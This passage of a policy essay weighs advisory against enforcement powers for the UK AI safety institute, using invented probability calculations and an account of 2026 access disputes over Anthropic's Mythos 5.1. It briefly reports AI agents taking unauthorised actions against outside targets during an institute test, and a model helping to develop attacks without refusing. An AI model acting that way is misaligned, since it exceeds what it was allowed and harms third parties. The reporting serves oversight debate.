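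Supporters of enforcement regard informal government pressure on companies as a poor substitute for a specific law. They can point to the White House's interventions in 2026, which five Democratic senators described as alternating between too passive and overstepping, as CyberScoop reported. A statute would set out who may act and on what evidence, and could give the company a right of appeal. It would also settle who is responsible for deciding which risks society should accept. Developers currently make the final decision, but the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee argued that such decisions must rest with a government accountable to Parliament.

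A government could hold an enforcement power in reserve for when cooperation fails, and rarely issue orders. This backstop would matter even if nobody used it, because both sides would negotiate knowing what could follow a refusal. In the pathogen example, they would then probably agree to a delay. This milder form of enforcement keeps much of what defenders of advisory status value, though they would say that developers would bring in lawyers as soon as the power existed.

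### The riskiest developer has the most reason to stay away

A voluntary scheme also lets companies choose whether to be tested. A careful company has good reason to take part, because it gets expert help and some public reassurance, and does not expect the testers to find much. A company that has cut back its safety work to launch sooner expects them to find problems, and can avoid this by declining the test or submitting a less worrying model. The scheme may therefore cover most of the industry and still miss the releases that most need testing.

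If a company delays a launch on an institute's advice, a rival that refused testing may take its customers in the meantime. That would make the company less likely to follow such advice again. A legal duty on every developer removes this disadvantage, which is one reason some companies might welcome it.

The argument assumes that developers lose little by refusing tests, which may be wrong. If most of an industry submits to testing, a company that refuses will stand out, and customers or insurers may trust it less. But that pressure works best against a company that refuses altogether. Outsiders may never learn that a participating company has held back one model, or has given testers three days when they needed three weeks.

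The case for this pattern rests on incentives. There is little direct evidence for it, because there are few frontier developers and outsiders cannot rank their models by danger before release. Still, it explains why a high participation rate is less reassuring than it looks.

### An illustrative calculation

Some invented numbers show how these arguments fit together. An institute helps to avert a dangerous release only if the developer takes part, the test finds the danger, and someone then acts on the finding. Suppose that under an advisory system the developer takes part with a probability of 0.8. If it does, the test finds the danger with a probability of 0.6, and if the test finds it, someone acts with a probability of 0.7. The chance of averting the release is the product of the three:

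0.8 × 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.34

Now suppose that legal powers raise both participation and action to 0.95. They don't reach 1, because companies evade rules and regulators hesitate. Companies may also become less open, so the chance of detection, *d*, may fall below 0.6. The chance of averting the release becomes 0.95 × *d* × 0.95, or about 0.9*d*. This is better than 0.34 as long as *d* stays above 0.37, so with these numbers, legal powers would be worth having even if they made the testers a third less likely to find the danger.

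The calculation can also treat the power to demand testing and the power to block a release separately:

| Power added to the advisory system | Chance of averting the release if detection stays at 0.6 | Detection needed to match the advisory system |
|---|---|---|
| Demand testing only | 0.40 | 0.51 |
| Block a release only | 0.46 | 0.44 |
| Both | 0.54 | 0.37 |

The power to block adds more in this example because action starts out lower than participation. Companies also have the most reason to fear this power, so it might do more damage to detection. A duty to submit to testing adds less, but companies would probably fear it less.

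If risky developers are the most likely to stay away, the figure of 0.8 is too high for the advisory system. If four of five developers take part, but the fifth is reckless and accounts for half of all dangerous releases, a dangerous release has only a 0.5 chance of coming from a participant. The advisory system then averts 21 per cent of dangerous releases, and detection under legal powers could fall to 0.23 before they did worse than the advisory system.

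Different assumptions can just as easily favour the advisory system. If companies nearly always take part and usually follow advice (0.95 and 0.9, say), the advisory system averts 51 per cent. Legal powers would then make things worse if detection fell even slightly, from 0.6 to below 0.57.

The calculation leaves out the losses from blocking harmless models, which matter a great deal if the tests are unreliable, and the possibility that developers would build safer models from the start if they knew a regulator could refuse them. The calculation does narrow the dispute. Most people on both sides expect legal powers to increase participation and action, but they disagree about how far detection would fall and how well the voluntary system already works.

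### Foreign developers and published weights

British enforcement powers may not reach the American and Chinese companies that develop most of the leading models, as the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee acknowledged. The Ada Lovelace Institute suggested making access for testers a condition of doing business in Britain, a market of nearly 70 million people. That would give a regulator some leverage over a company that wanted British customers. But the company could still release the model everywhere else, and a criminal in another country could use it against a British hospital.

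Suppose, using the same invented numbers, that British powers reach the developers of only half of all dangerous models. If the other developers keep cooperating voluntarily, and detection falls equally for both groups, legal powers are an improvement as long as detection stays above 0.46. But if the other developers resent the law and stop cooperating, Britain averts only 27 per cent of dangerous releases, compared with 34 per cent under the advisory system, even if detection stays at 0.6 among developers the law covers. Britain would therefore need to write a law that keeps developers outside its reach willing to cooperate.

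The US government is the best placed to use enforcement powers because several of the leading developers are American companies. The objection about jurisdiction has little force against an American regulator of American models. US senators have asked for standards and testing sites.

Some developers publish their models' weights, which makes enforcement harder because anyone with a copy can run the model privately and remove its safeguards. A regulator could order the developer to withdraw the model, but the copies would remain. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* notes that developers cannot enforce safeguards on a model that people have already downloaded either. ControlAI's licences would not help much, because running a downloaded model takes far less computing power than the threshold for a compute licence.

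These "open-weight" models are close behind the closed ones. The AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, found that the cyber capabilities of the open models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro roughly matched those of leading closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, the gap had been six to ten months. The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance* adds that the open models are much cheaper to run, and that the institute warned that defenders have less time to prepare for new kinds of attack.

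The size of the gap depends on the task. In a later joint assessment of Kimi K3, the British and American institutes used 41 flaws in the software that runs web programs in Google's Chrome browser. The leading American models averaged 76.2 per cent, while Kimi K3 scored well below them but beat GLM-5.2. Kimi K3 also helped to develop attacks without refusing, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

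If the July estimate holds, a government that blocked a closed model because of its hacking ability would gain about four to seven months before anyone could download a similarly capable model. Defenders could do a lot in that time, particularly if the developer let them use the blocked model to find and fix weaknesses in their own systems. The delay might be longer if open-weight developers train partly on the outputs of closed models, since the block would leave them less to train on. But the block would still only delay access, and the estimate covers only cyber capabilities, so the gap may be quite different for biology.

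Supporters of enforcement argue that governments must act before a developer publishes a model's weights, because nobody can recall the model afterward. If a developer ignores an institute that can only give advice, the institute has no later chance to prevent the release. The Commons committee included weak safeguards for "irreversible release" among the ten gaps it identified for Britain. This is a good argument for a power over domestic developers who plan to publish their weights. Such a power would not reach a Chinese developer publishing from China, so the committee is taking evidence on a global convention on AI safety, which it hopes Britain will help to secure during its G20 presidency in 2027.

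## The case for a separate regulator

A government can hold power over AI releases without giving it to its AI safety institute. The institute would keep testing models and advising developers, and a regulator or minister would decide whether to act on its findings. People who favour this division agree with supporters of enforcement that someone should be able to stop a dangerous release, and with defenders of advisory status that companies tell more to a tester who cannot punish them. Whether Britain can have both that power and that openness depends on how much companies would tell the institute once they knew its findings might reach a regulator or minister.

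Two British proposals develop the idea. The Tony Blair Institute, a think tank, published its position paper in September 2024 after consulting industry, universities and civil society. Contributors included a co-founder of Anthropic and public policy directors at Microsoft and Meta, though they did not necessarily endorse every point. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, 2025) made a similar proposal the following July. It was written for the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation.

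### How the release loop would change

In the earlier example, the institute discovers two weeks before launch that the model would help a novice make a dangerous pathogen, and the developer disagrees.

In the mildest version of the proposal, Parliament gives the institute a statutory footing but no power over developers, who still decide whether to launch and can refuse to show the institute their next model. The statute would protect the institute from ministers, who could not close it or rewrite its duties without going back to Parliament. It could also let the institute publish warnings that ministers would rather keep quiet, which might shame a developer into delaying a launch.

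A stronger version puts a frontier AI regulator beside the institute. The institute sends its finding to the regulator, which can order a delay or a repair. This supplies the missing enforcement power but adds a handover. Within two weeks, the regulator has to receive the finding, understand it, and trust it enough to defend an order in court. A regulator with few technical staff will have to take the institute's word, while one with many will compete with the institute for the same small group of researchers.

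Ministers could also hold the power themselves and use it only if persuasion fails. The government would not have to build a new body, and ministers can move quickly, as Andy Burnham did when the institute's directors wrote to him in November 2026. But ministers also want companies to invest in Britain. Ritchie and colleagues quote Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, saying that he was dealing with companies "outspending our entire British state" on innovation and that government should show some humility. A minister who felt that way might hesitate to delay a launch by one of those companies.

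The invented numbers from the case for enforcement give a rough idea of how much is lost in the handover. In that example, the chance was 0.8 that a developer took part, 0.6 that the test found the danger and 0.7 that the developer acted on advice. A single body that could both test models and block releases raised the last figure to 0.95 and averted 46 per cent of dangerous releases, if companies stayed as open as before.

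Now suppose that a separate regulator holds the power to block, and that the handover works four times in five. When it fails, the decision falls back to the developer. The chance that someone acts is then:

0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.90

The two bodies together avert 0.8 × 0.6 × 0.90, or 43 per cent. That is slightly worse than the single body, so separation is worthwhile only if a merger would make companies more guarded. With these numbers, the merger would have to reduce detection from 0.6 to below 0.57, which is a small drop. But if companies are just as guarded with a separate tester, separation gains nothing. For example, if detection falls to 0.5 under both arrangements, the single body averts 38 per cent and the separate bodies avert 36 per cent.

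### Where the power should sit

The Tony Blair Institute wanted the UK's AI safety institute to be independent but to have no part in enforcement. It compared the safety institute to NIST and to the National Physical Laboratory, Britain's measurement institute, which have technical authority without being regulators. It thought the safety institute would lose industry's trust if it became a regulator.

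Its closest model was the National Data Guardian, an official who advises on the use of patients' data. The guardian is legally independent of the health department but only issues guidance, while the Information Commissioner's Office holds the regulatory powers. This model is good on independence but less useful on access, because the guardian does not need companies to volunteer an unreleased product worth billions of pounds.

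The Tony Blair Institute also cited the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, an earlier advisory body on AI, as a warning. The government had meant to make the centre independent but never did, and the think tank believed this made it less effective.

The Tony Blair Institute proposed that existing regulators handle enforcement first, with clearer responsibilities. A new regulator for frontier AI might follow, but would probably take several years to set up. In the meantime, ministers could use evidence from the AI safety institute to penalise companies that broke binding rules. The Tony Blair Institute warned against politicising these penalties and called for safeguards, but did not specify any.

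Existing regulators would have been a weak place to start because they would have struggled to judge the evidence that the AI Safety Institute sent them. By the Tony Blair Institute's own figures, the government had given them £10 million to build up their work on AI, compared with £400 million for the AI Safety Institute until the end of the decade.

The think tank was also unsure how much penalties could achieve, because it thought that fines had little effect on companies' behaviour and that Britain could hardly block a model worldwide on its own. It still wanted the bill to include enforcement powers, partly to signal that compliance mattered, but a power that both sides expect to fail is a poor signal. It also suggested withholding government contracts or access to British resources such as the health database UK Biobank, which looks more useful because Britain controls those things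 wherever the developer is based.

In 2024 the Tony Blair Institute judged that frontier models posed limited risks to cybersecurity, biosecurity and national security, so a new regulator could wait. A year later, Ritchie and colleagues at GovAI thought the models were already powerful enough to need their own rules. Later evidence supports GovAI's view, at least on cyber risks. *Artificial intelligence update* (Narayan, 2026), a statement to Parliament in September 2026, cited the AI Security Institute's finding that the length of cyber tasks that models could reliably complete had doubled every five months since late 2024.

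Ritchie and colleagues also argued against the government's long-standing preference for regulating AI only where people use it. A developer usually knows more about a model than its customers do and, unlike them, can change the training data or teach the model to refuse a request. They pointed out that other industries have rules at several stages. For example, a drug company has to show that a medicine is safe, and a doctor still has to prescribe it properly.

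Their regulator would enforce three broad principles and let companies work out how to meet them:

- Companies must not impose intolerable risks on society when they develop or deploy a model.
- They must protect the model from theft.
- They must give relevant information to regulators, users and the businesses that build on the model.

One option they suggested was to cover models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, ten times the threshold at which ControlAI would require a training licence. They expected that this figure would need regular adjustment and would need to be used alongside other measures, such as a model's number of users or its dangerous capabilities.

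ControlAI would make the institute the regulator, while Ritchie and colleagues leaned cautiously towards separation. They wrote that the best option "might include" keeping the institute as a separate source of expertise that informs an independent regulator, much as the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) advises on cyber defence. They repeated the argument that a regulator would find it harder to do science with the companies, and added that this argument would be stronger if the Trump administration treated foreign rules on American models as overreach. But they also wanted the regulator to have significant expertise, so even with separate bodies, Britain would still need to find good technical people for enforcement.

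### What happened to the promised statutory footing

Labour promised both legal duties for developers and a new status for the institute. In its 2024 manifesto, which Ritchie and colleagues quote, the party committed to "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models". In the first King's Speech after the election, which set out its planned laws, the government said it would seek to establish suitable legislation but did not fully commit to a bill in that session.

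By September 2024, the technology department wanted a bill that would make AI companies' voluntary safety commitments legally binding, according to press reports cited by the Tony Blair Institute. The bill would also turn the AI Safety Institute into an arm's-length body, which works at some distance from ministers.

In January 2025, the government responded to the AI Opportunities Action Plan, a set of 50 recommendations it had commissioned on making use of AI. It accepted almost all of them, and the plan supported continuing the institute's evaluations. But Keir Starmer, the Prime Minister at the time, wrote in his introduction that Britain would "test AI long before we regulate". Ritchie and colleagues suggest that one reason for the delay may have been fear of losing investment, particularly from American companies that could easily go elsewhere.

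The bill then dropped out of the government's programme. Jones (2026), in *King's Speech signals diffuse UK digital policy agenda, but no AI bill*, found no standalone AI bill in the speech of 13 May 2026. Osborne Clarke's *Regulatory Outlook* counted 37 planned bills and found no mention of further AI regulation. One bill did offer a statutory footing, but to "sandboxes", schemes in which businesses can try new products under temporarily relaxed rules.

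Burnham's government has sounded more worried about AI, but its main announcements, the September statement to Parliament and the Prime Minister's Office's announcement of 30 November, did not mention the promised statutory footing for the institute. In October, *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) described the government as struggling to agree on how far rules should go and which risks they should address. As of early December 2026, Parliament has not put the institute on a statutory footing.

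Ministers have instead concentrated on the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which is still before Parliament. It would require essential services such as hospitals and energy companies to manage cyber threats and report serious attacks within 24 hours, with tougher fines for failures. It would also cover data centres and companies that manage other organisations' IT. After AI agents broke into real systems during tests over the summer, Narayan said he would consider whether the regime's rules needed strengthening, and that the institute would supply evidence and expertise.

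This is a small-scale version of the separate-regulator approach, since the institute provides the evidence and other bodies hold the enforcement powers. But the duties ministers have described fall mainly on organisations that AI might attack. A regulator could fine a hospital for weak defences while the developer whose model broke in kept selling it.

The government may extend the bill, though it has been vague about how. In October, Muncaster's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans* (2026) reported that ministers would amend it to cover AI systems escaping human control and the reporting of serious incidents and near misses. The official press release, the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026), said only that the government would "explore" strengthening parts of the bill and the wider regime. In November, the Prime Minister's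 Office announced only one amendment, which would commit ministers to reviewing whether the bill should cover government services.

In his October speech, *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, Narayan (2026) compared the moment to 1833, when Britain appointed its first four factory inspectors. He argued that earlier laws against child labour had achieved little because the state could not enforce them, and he praised the AI Security Institute as the kind of expert body that such moments require. The comparison is awkward for the government because the factory inspectors, though far too few, had laws to enforce. The institute has plenty of experts but no law to enforce against developers.

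The letter Burnham made public in November exposed the same gap. According to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026), the institute warned that current safety methods had "significant limitations" and that there was no reliable proof they would work for more powerful systems. Burnham took the warning seriously and spoke to the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind. A backstop power would have given him recourse if companies refused his requests.

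### Would developers believe in the separation?

A weakness of this arrangement is that a developer may treat the institute as part of the regulator if the institute's results can reach the regulator. The developer's lawyers will ask what happens to the findings, and it will not reassure them that the testers work for a separate body.

The Tony Blair Institute's own proposal makes this problem worse. The think tank wanted to protect the safety institute's trusted relationship with companies, but it also wanted the safety institute to monitor their compliance with the rules, report on it publicly, and provide the evidence on which ministers would impose penalties. A company that let the safety institute in would be giving access to the main source of evidence against it. The comparison with measurement laboratories does not help much here, because a laboratory can define the standard that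 a regulator uses without ever giving evidence about a particular company.

One possible answer is an information barrier, a rule that limits what the tester may pass on. Neither British proposal includes a design for one. The Tony Blair Institute would let the safety institute share information with regulators and the public only for "clearly defined purposes" and with respect for trade secrets. But one intended purpose was to help regulators hold developers to their safety commitments, which is the use developers would fear.

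GovAI's comparison with the NCSC suggests a stricter rule. In a 2023 memorandum with the Information Commissioner's Office, which can fine companies for failing to protect personal data, the NCSC agreed not to pass on what a company tells it about a cyber incident unless the company consents. A company can therefore ask the NCSC for help without worrying that it is giving the regulator evidence against itself. The regulator loses fairly little information under this rule because companies have a separate legal duty to report serious breaches of personal data.

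A consent rule would work badly for AI unless the regulator had a similar source of information of its own. In the pathogen example, the developer could refuse consent and launch the model, and the regulator would know nothing about the danger. Air accident investigators, who make recommendations and leave enforcement to others, have an easier task here because they arrive after a crash that everybody knows about.

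The government could have the institute keep ordinary findings confidential and give the developer time to fix problems, but notify the regulator if the developer planned to launch with a serious one unresolved. This would keep private most of the embarrassing details that companies worry about and give them a good reason to fix the worst flaws. But it would also give developers a reason to withhold models they expected to do badly, which they could do as long as access remained voluntary.

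Another option is to let the regulator block a release based on information a company volunteered, but not fine the company over it. This would remove one reason to withhold information, though probably the smaller one. If the Tony Blair Institute is right that fines barely affect these companies, they fear losing three months to a competitor more.

It may work better to separate compliance testing from the institute's research. The Tony Blair Institute suggested that the safety institute should concentrate on developing methods and standards, and that a market of outside assessors could check whether companies met them. The regulator would then rely on the assessors' reports, and the safety institute's researchers could study models without collecting evidence for the regulator. But developers might choose and pay their own assessors. Private firms also cannot easily run tests that depend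 on secret knowledge of weapons, so the safety institute would still be the regulator's only good source on some of the worst dangers.

Any barrier also has to withstand pressure from the government that created it. The institute's staff now work for ministers. If ministers also held the backstop power, officials' promise to keep a company's secrets from their own minister would be hard to believe, especially in an emergency. Statutory independence would make the promise more credible, because the institute could cite the law when refusing to hand over information. Giving ministers a backstop power is quicker than creating a new regulator, but it makes the institute's statutory independence more important.

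## Does voluntary cooperation secure access to models?

An institute needs access to a model before its release, regardless of who has the power to stop that release. Britain has relied on developers' consent for this access since 2023. The voluntary arrangement worked slowly at first and then rather well. In September 2026, it failed for at least one important model, apparently because the American government wanted to examine the model first.

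### Access from 2023 to 2025

The pledges of priority access that companies made in 2023 are loose enough that a company can honour them by handing over a model two months or two days before launch, with or without its safeguards. In 2024 the Ada Lovelace Institute found that most of the leading developers had not given the UK AI Safety Institute the early access it wanted.

Access improved in the second half of 2024. OpenAI and Anthropic signed agreements with the US centre in August, and by December the British and American institutes had jointly examined a model from each company before release. The written agreements probably helped. It may also have helped that the companies' own government was now asking alongside the British one, in which case British access already depended partly on US involvement.

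By September 2025, voluntary cooperation gave government researchers access to models during development. Ticong (2026), in *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*, recalls that Anthropic described giving them unreleased configurations of its systems at several stages, along with internal security information. The researchers also had early versions of the safeguards and data on the classifiers, which detect dangerous requests, and looked for ways around these defences. Anthropic changed its defences in response to their findings. That December, Google DeepMind signed a memorandum on safety research with the UK institute.

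This is good evidence for the advisory side. No law required any of it, and a statute drafted in 2023 might well have required less. But the public record probably makes the voluntary system look more successful than it is. The UK institute had evaluated more than 30 models by the end of 2025, and that number is hard to interpret without knowing how many it had asked to evaluate. Refusals can go unreported because developers have no reason to announce them and an institute that depends on good relations with developers has little reason to complain. The refusal of September 2026 became public because people familiar with the matter talked to the Financial Times.

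### September and October 2026

The dispute stems from President Trump's June order. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, points out that the order's voluntary preview puts the US government ahead of every other partner. Britain's testers would therefore come second at best. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) adds that the order reportedly began with a 90-day period, which lobbying shortened.

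On 1 September, Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5.1, a model for cybersecurity and the life sciences with looser safeguards than its public models. It offered the model only to vetted American organisations and did not submit it to the UK institute. *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* (Jones, 2026) calls this the first time the company had bypassed the institute. Similar American organisations did get the model, according to a Financial Times report relayed in *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* (Kelly, 2026). Anthropic said it was working with the US government to extend access to more partners, at home and abroad, "as quickly as possible".

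The public version, Claude Fable 5.1, uses the same underlying model, so British testers could presumably study it as customers. But its safeguards block some work that Mythos 5.1 allows, and testers especially need to know what the model can do without those safeguards.

Two days later OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, which the institute had tested beforehand. OpenAI rates Astra's cyber capability as "critical", so danger alone probably doesn't fully explain why Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1 from the institute. Anthropic had also let the institute test the previous model, Mythos 5, while restricting it to selected American organisations. Ticong asks why Mythos 5.1 was different.

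Anthropic may have hesitated to give AISI a successor model because of the testing accident that the institute disclosed in August. AISI's *Incident Report* says its security team noticed unusual data leaving its research systems on 28 July and contained the problem within about an hour. AI agents had gone after outside targets in 10 of the test's 122 runs. Ticong counts 19 unauthorised actions, 17 of which involved Mythos 5. Anthropic afterwards paused some outside cyber tests, and it would be understandable if it was still wary of the same testers five weeks after the accident. This is speculation, though. Anthropic publicly cited coordination with the US government, and the accident had not stopped OpenAI from sharing Astra.

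A more likely explanation appeared on 24 September, when Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from the UK institute until the US government had tested them. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, which advises the president on cybersecurity. Politico's sources were a person familiar with the matter and a senior administration official, according to *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (Deccan Chronicle, 2026), a Reuters story. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) says a British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg the next day.

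The American official said the US government wanted to make sure US systems were secure before companies shared the models with partners. The official said the US came first "because they're American companies", and that this had "been our policy with every new frontier model".

The security argument has some merit. If a model is very good at finding flaws in software, a government will want to repair its own systems before the model is widely available. But the UK institute is a small group of testers whose job is to find such problems, and showing them a model adds little risk unless they leak it or lose control of it. The July accident makes a loss of control seem less far-fetched. Politics may also have played a part. Trump had said that "globalist" organisations should not interfere in the development of American models, according to the Russian newspaper Kommersant's *США уступили Британии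 и разрешили передавать ей ИИ-модели для проверки* (2026).

*White House tells AI giants to hold models back* (Koopman, 2026) reports that Henry de Zoete, the institute's director, acknowledged earlier in September that the institute had not received Mythos 5.1, but said it kept "strong relationships with all frontier AI developers" and mentioned the Astra test. He could hardly have said more, because criticising Anthropic might have put further access at risk and he had no legal right to invoke.

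The only confirmed loss of access is to Mythos 5.1. Anthropic and OpenAI launched three more models on 22 September, two days before Politico's story, and Kelly names these as the models the request affected. Neither company replied when he asked them to confirm this.

| Model | Launch in 2026 | The UK institute's access |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 (Anthropic) | June | Tested it, although Anthropic restricted the model to selected US organisations |
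| Claude Mythos 5.1 (Anthropic) | 1 September | None before launch |
| GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | 3 September | Tested it before launch |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | 22 September | Reportedly none before launch, but unconfirmed |
| GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna (OpenAI) | 22 September | Reportedly none before launch, but unconfirmed |

On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the Trump administration had reversed course and would again let developers, including Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI, show the institute their models before release. The newspaper credited the change to behind-the-scenes lobbying by Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister (Butcher, 2026, *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban*). Reuters could not get an immediate comment from the administration, OpenAI or Anthropic (The Straits Times, 2026, *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models*).

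Cavanaugh and Camilleri write that access returned after 17 days, which is the time between the two newspaper reports. But the institute went without access to Mythos 5.1 for at least 40 days after its launch. The gap may have been longer, because the October reports described permission to share models, which a developer still has to use. Either way, the institute had missed its chance to find flaws in Mythos 5.1 that Anthropic could fix before anyone used the model.

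### Whose goodwill ran out?

Anthropic may have withheld Mythos 5.1 from the UK institute because the US government asked it to, rather than because it feared what the testers might find, which is the usual worry about voluntary testing. The company had given the institute unusually deep access for at least a year, and the institute's findings had helped it improve its safeguards. If the request was the reason, the unwillingness to cooperate was mostly the US government's.

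The dates leave some doubt about whether Anthropic's decision was a response to the White House's request, as Butcher and Kommersant both say it was. Anthropic launched the model without a British test on 1 September. Both sources date the request to September, and Kommersant puts it at the end of the month. If Kommersant's date is right, the request cannot explain the original decision. The White House may have made its wishes known privately earlier, since the official spoke of an existing policy. Or Anthropic may have guessed what Washington wanted and acted before anyone asked, in which case the company deserves more of the responsibility. Politico reported only that Anthropic appeared to have agreed so far.

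OpenAI's behaviour also complicates the official's account. If the policy covered every new frontier model, it presumably covered Astra, which the British tested before its release. The Americans may have already finished with Astra by then, or the policy may have been looser or newer than the official suggested.

Anthropic had strong reasons to comply with even an informal request, because the government had already shown that it could restrict who used the company's models. *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the administration barred foreigners from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June, and that by July it was deciding which companies could use new models from Anthropic and OpenAI.

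A British institute that tests American models needs consent from both the developer and the US government. Its advisory role helps considerably in getting the developer's consent, but gives the White House no reason to agree unless the White House also values the institute's findings.

The same problem would arise with other countries' companies, and might be worse. The UK institute could assess China's Kimi K3 in July because the model's weights were publicly available. If Chinese developers stopped publishing their weights, Britain would need consent from both the companies and the Chinese government, and it has much less to offer them.

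### Would a British legal power have helped?

Suppose Parliament had passed a law in 2025 that barred developers from offering a frontier model to British customers until they had let the institute test it.

This law would have done nothing about Mythos 5.1, because Anthropic was offering the model only to American organisations and had no British launch to delay. The EU's AI Act has a similar limit, since its rules for general-purpose models apply to companies that place them on the European market. Parliament could demand access to every sufficiently capable model wherever the developer sells it, but Britain would have trouble enforcing that against companies whose staff and computers are mostly in America. This is a serious weakness in the case for enforcement powers, because developers may well restrict their most dangerous models to a few customers at home.

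The law would have had more effect on the three models of 22 September, assuming that OpenAI and Anthropic wanted British customers for them. The companies would then have faced conflicting demands, because the US government was asking them to keep the models from the British until it had finished its review, while British law would have required them to submit the models before launch.

A company could satisfy both governments by letting the Americans test first, then the British, and launching in Britain last. Washington had asked to be the first tester, not the only one. British customers would wait longer, and people elsewhere might already be using the model by the time the British institute found a flaw. But the institute would get its test, and the developer could still fix the flaw for everyone. A legal power would therefore have been quite useful in a dispute about the order of testing.

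The conflict is much worse if the US government forbids sharing altogether. In June it put export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 that applied to all foreign nationals. *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power*, from the Stimson Center, an American foreign policy think tank, says that Anthropic withdrew both models completely because complying was so complex. If such controls also covered British officials, a developer would break American law by obeying a British testing law.

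A hypothetical example suggests that the developer would probably obey the US government over Britain's. Suppose Britain provides 5 per cent of the company's sales, spread evenly over the year. Being kept out of the British market for 30 days would cost it 0.05 × 30/365, or about 0.4 per cent of a year's sales, and losing Britain for the whole year would cost 5 per cent. If the US government made the company suspend its models everywhere for 30 days, it would lose 30/365, or about 8 per cent, which is more than it would lose from a full year without British customers. Britain would have more leverage if it acted together with the EU or other large markets.

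The penalty would also hurt Britain. Its businesses would lose access to the model, including security teams that might use it to find weaknesses before attackers did. *Trump to reject UK plea over Anthropic ban* (Koopman, 2026) describes how exposed the country already felt in June, when British users lost access to Anthropic's best models on Washington's orders. Ministers would find it awkward to explain why Britain was now imposing a similar loss on itself. Developers would know this and might not believe the threat.

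Like its supporters, I think the law could still help. The White House made a request in September, and a company can decline a request more easily if it has a legal reason. Under the voluntary system, an executive who shared a model with the British would have been doing a favour for a foreign government against the wishes of her own. With a law in place, she could have told the White House that the company had to share the model or give up its British customers. That might have been enough to secure access to Opus 5.5, Sol and Luna. It might also have provoked the White House into replacing its request with an export control, which would have left the institute worse off.

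A narrower duty might avoid some of this trouble. Parliament could require developers with British customers to tell the institute about every frontier model they are about to launch anywhere, including its launch date and whether another government has asked them to withhold it. The institute would not get to test the model, but ministers would know about the problem before launch and could start lobbying then. This would have helped in September, when Mythos 5.1 had been out for over a week before other outlets picked up the Financial Times story about it. The US government could forbid this kind of disclosure too, although that would be harder to justify on security grounds.

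### Why did Washington change its mind?

People who want enforcement powers can fairly say that advisory status left the institute unable to appeal to a court or penalize anyone when it lost access. It got its access back because a minister lobbied a foreign government and that government relented. As far as the reports show, nothing prevents the White House from making the same request again before the next launch. Cavanaugh and Camilleri, who admire the institute, conclude that it can no longer take privileged access for granted.

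Defenders of advisory status can reply that the institute regained its access within 17 days without any law. Parliament could not have passed a bill in that time, and a legal dispute with OpenAI or Anthropic could easily have lasted longer. On this view, the Americans relented because British testing helps American companies find flaws before criminals do, and because the institute threatened nobody.

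Events in June give the second reading some support. Keir Starmer, then Prime Minister, lobbied for a British exemption from the export controls, but a source told the Telegraph there was "zero chance" of it. American officials indicated they would sooner lift the controls for everyone than for Britain alone. In October, however, Britain got a concession for its institute. One difference is that Starmer was asking on behalf of ordinary British users, who offered the White House nothing in particular, while Narayan was asking for testers. But Narayan was also asking for much less, since it is easier to let a few dozen officials see a model than to open it to a whole country.

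Washington may also have had reasons unrelated to the institute. The Straits Times reports that on 9 October, two days before the news about Britain, Trump's new AI task force had said developers must report security incidents, so the administration may have been becoming more supportive of safety measures generally. Some of Trump's allies had also criticised limits on access. Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026) quotes David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, warning in June that the administration was departing from its own pro-innovation strategy.

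Britain may also have gained access through a diplomatic bargain, though there is little sign of one. On 12 October, the day after the Telegraph's story, Narayan gave the speech in which he told developers not to release systems they could not control. That would be surprising if Britain had promised to keep quiet about regulation in return for access. A promise not to give the institute legal powers would fit the facts better, since Narayan did not offer it any in the speech, but ministers had been avoiding such powers long before September.

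The British and American governments could settle much of this by publishing their correspondence. If Narayan's case rested on the institute's results, and American agencies said they wanted to keep receiving them, the usefulness explanation would be much stronger. It would be stronger still if OpenAI and Anthropic had asked the White House to restore the tests, since companies do not usually lobby for scrutiny that does not benefit them. If the letters were mostly about trade or defence, we would learn little about advisory institutes from the episode, because a minister responsible for a regulator could have made the same deal.

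The White House had asked companies to wait until it had tested the new models. If it finished testing them in early October, the permission may have followed from that original policy, and British lobbying would deserve less credit.

Future launches will show better than the letters whether the British institute has regained the access it lost. It will have done so if it receives models at the same time as the Americans, with enough days before launch to repair a safeguard. If it receives them only after the Americans have finished, the British have stopped objecting, but the arrangement the White House asked for in September remains in place.

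## Who has changed or stopped a release?

AI safety institutes have helped developers repair safeguards, but there is little sign that they have stopped a release. Each decision to withdraw or restrict a model in 2026 came from the White House, the US Commerce Department or the developer. The institutes' test results played a small or unclear part in those decisions.

### What the institutes' findings changed

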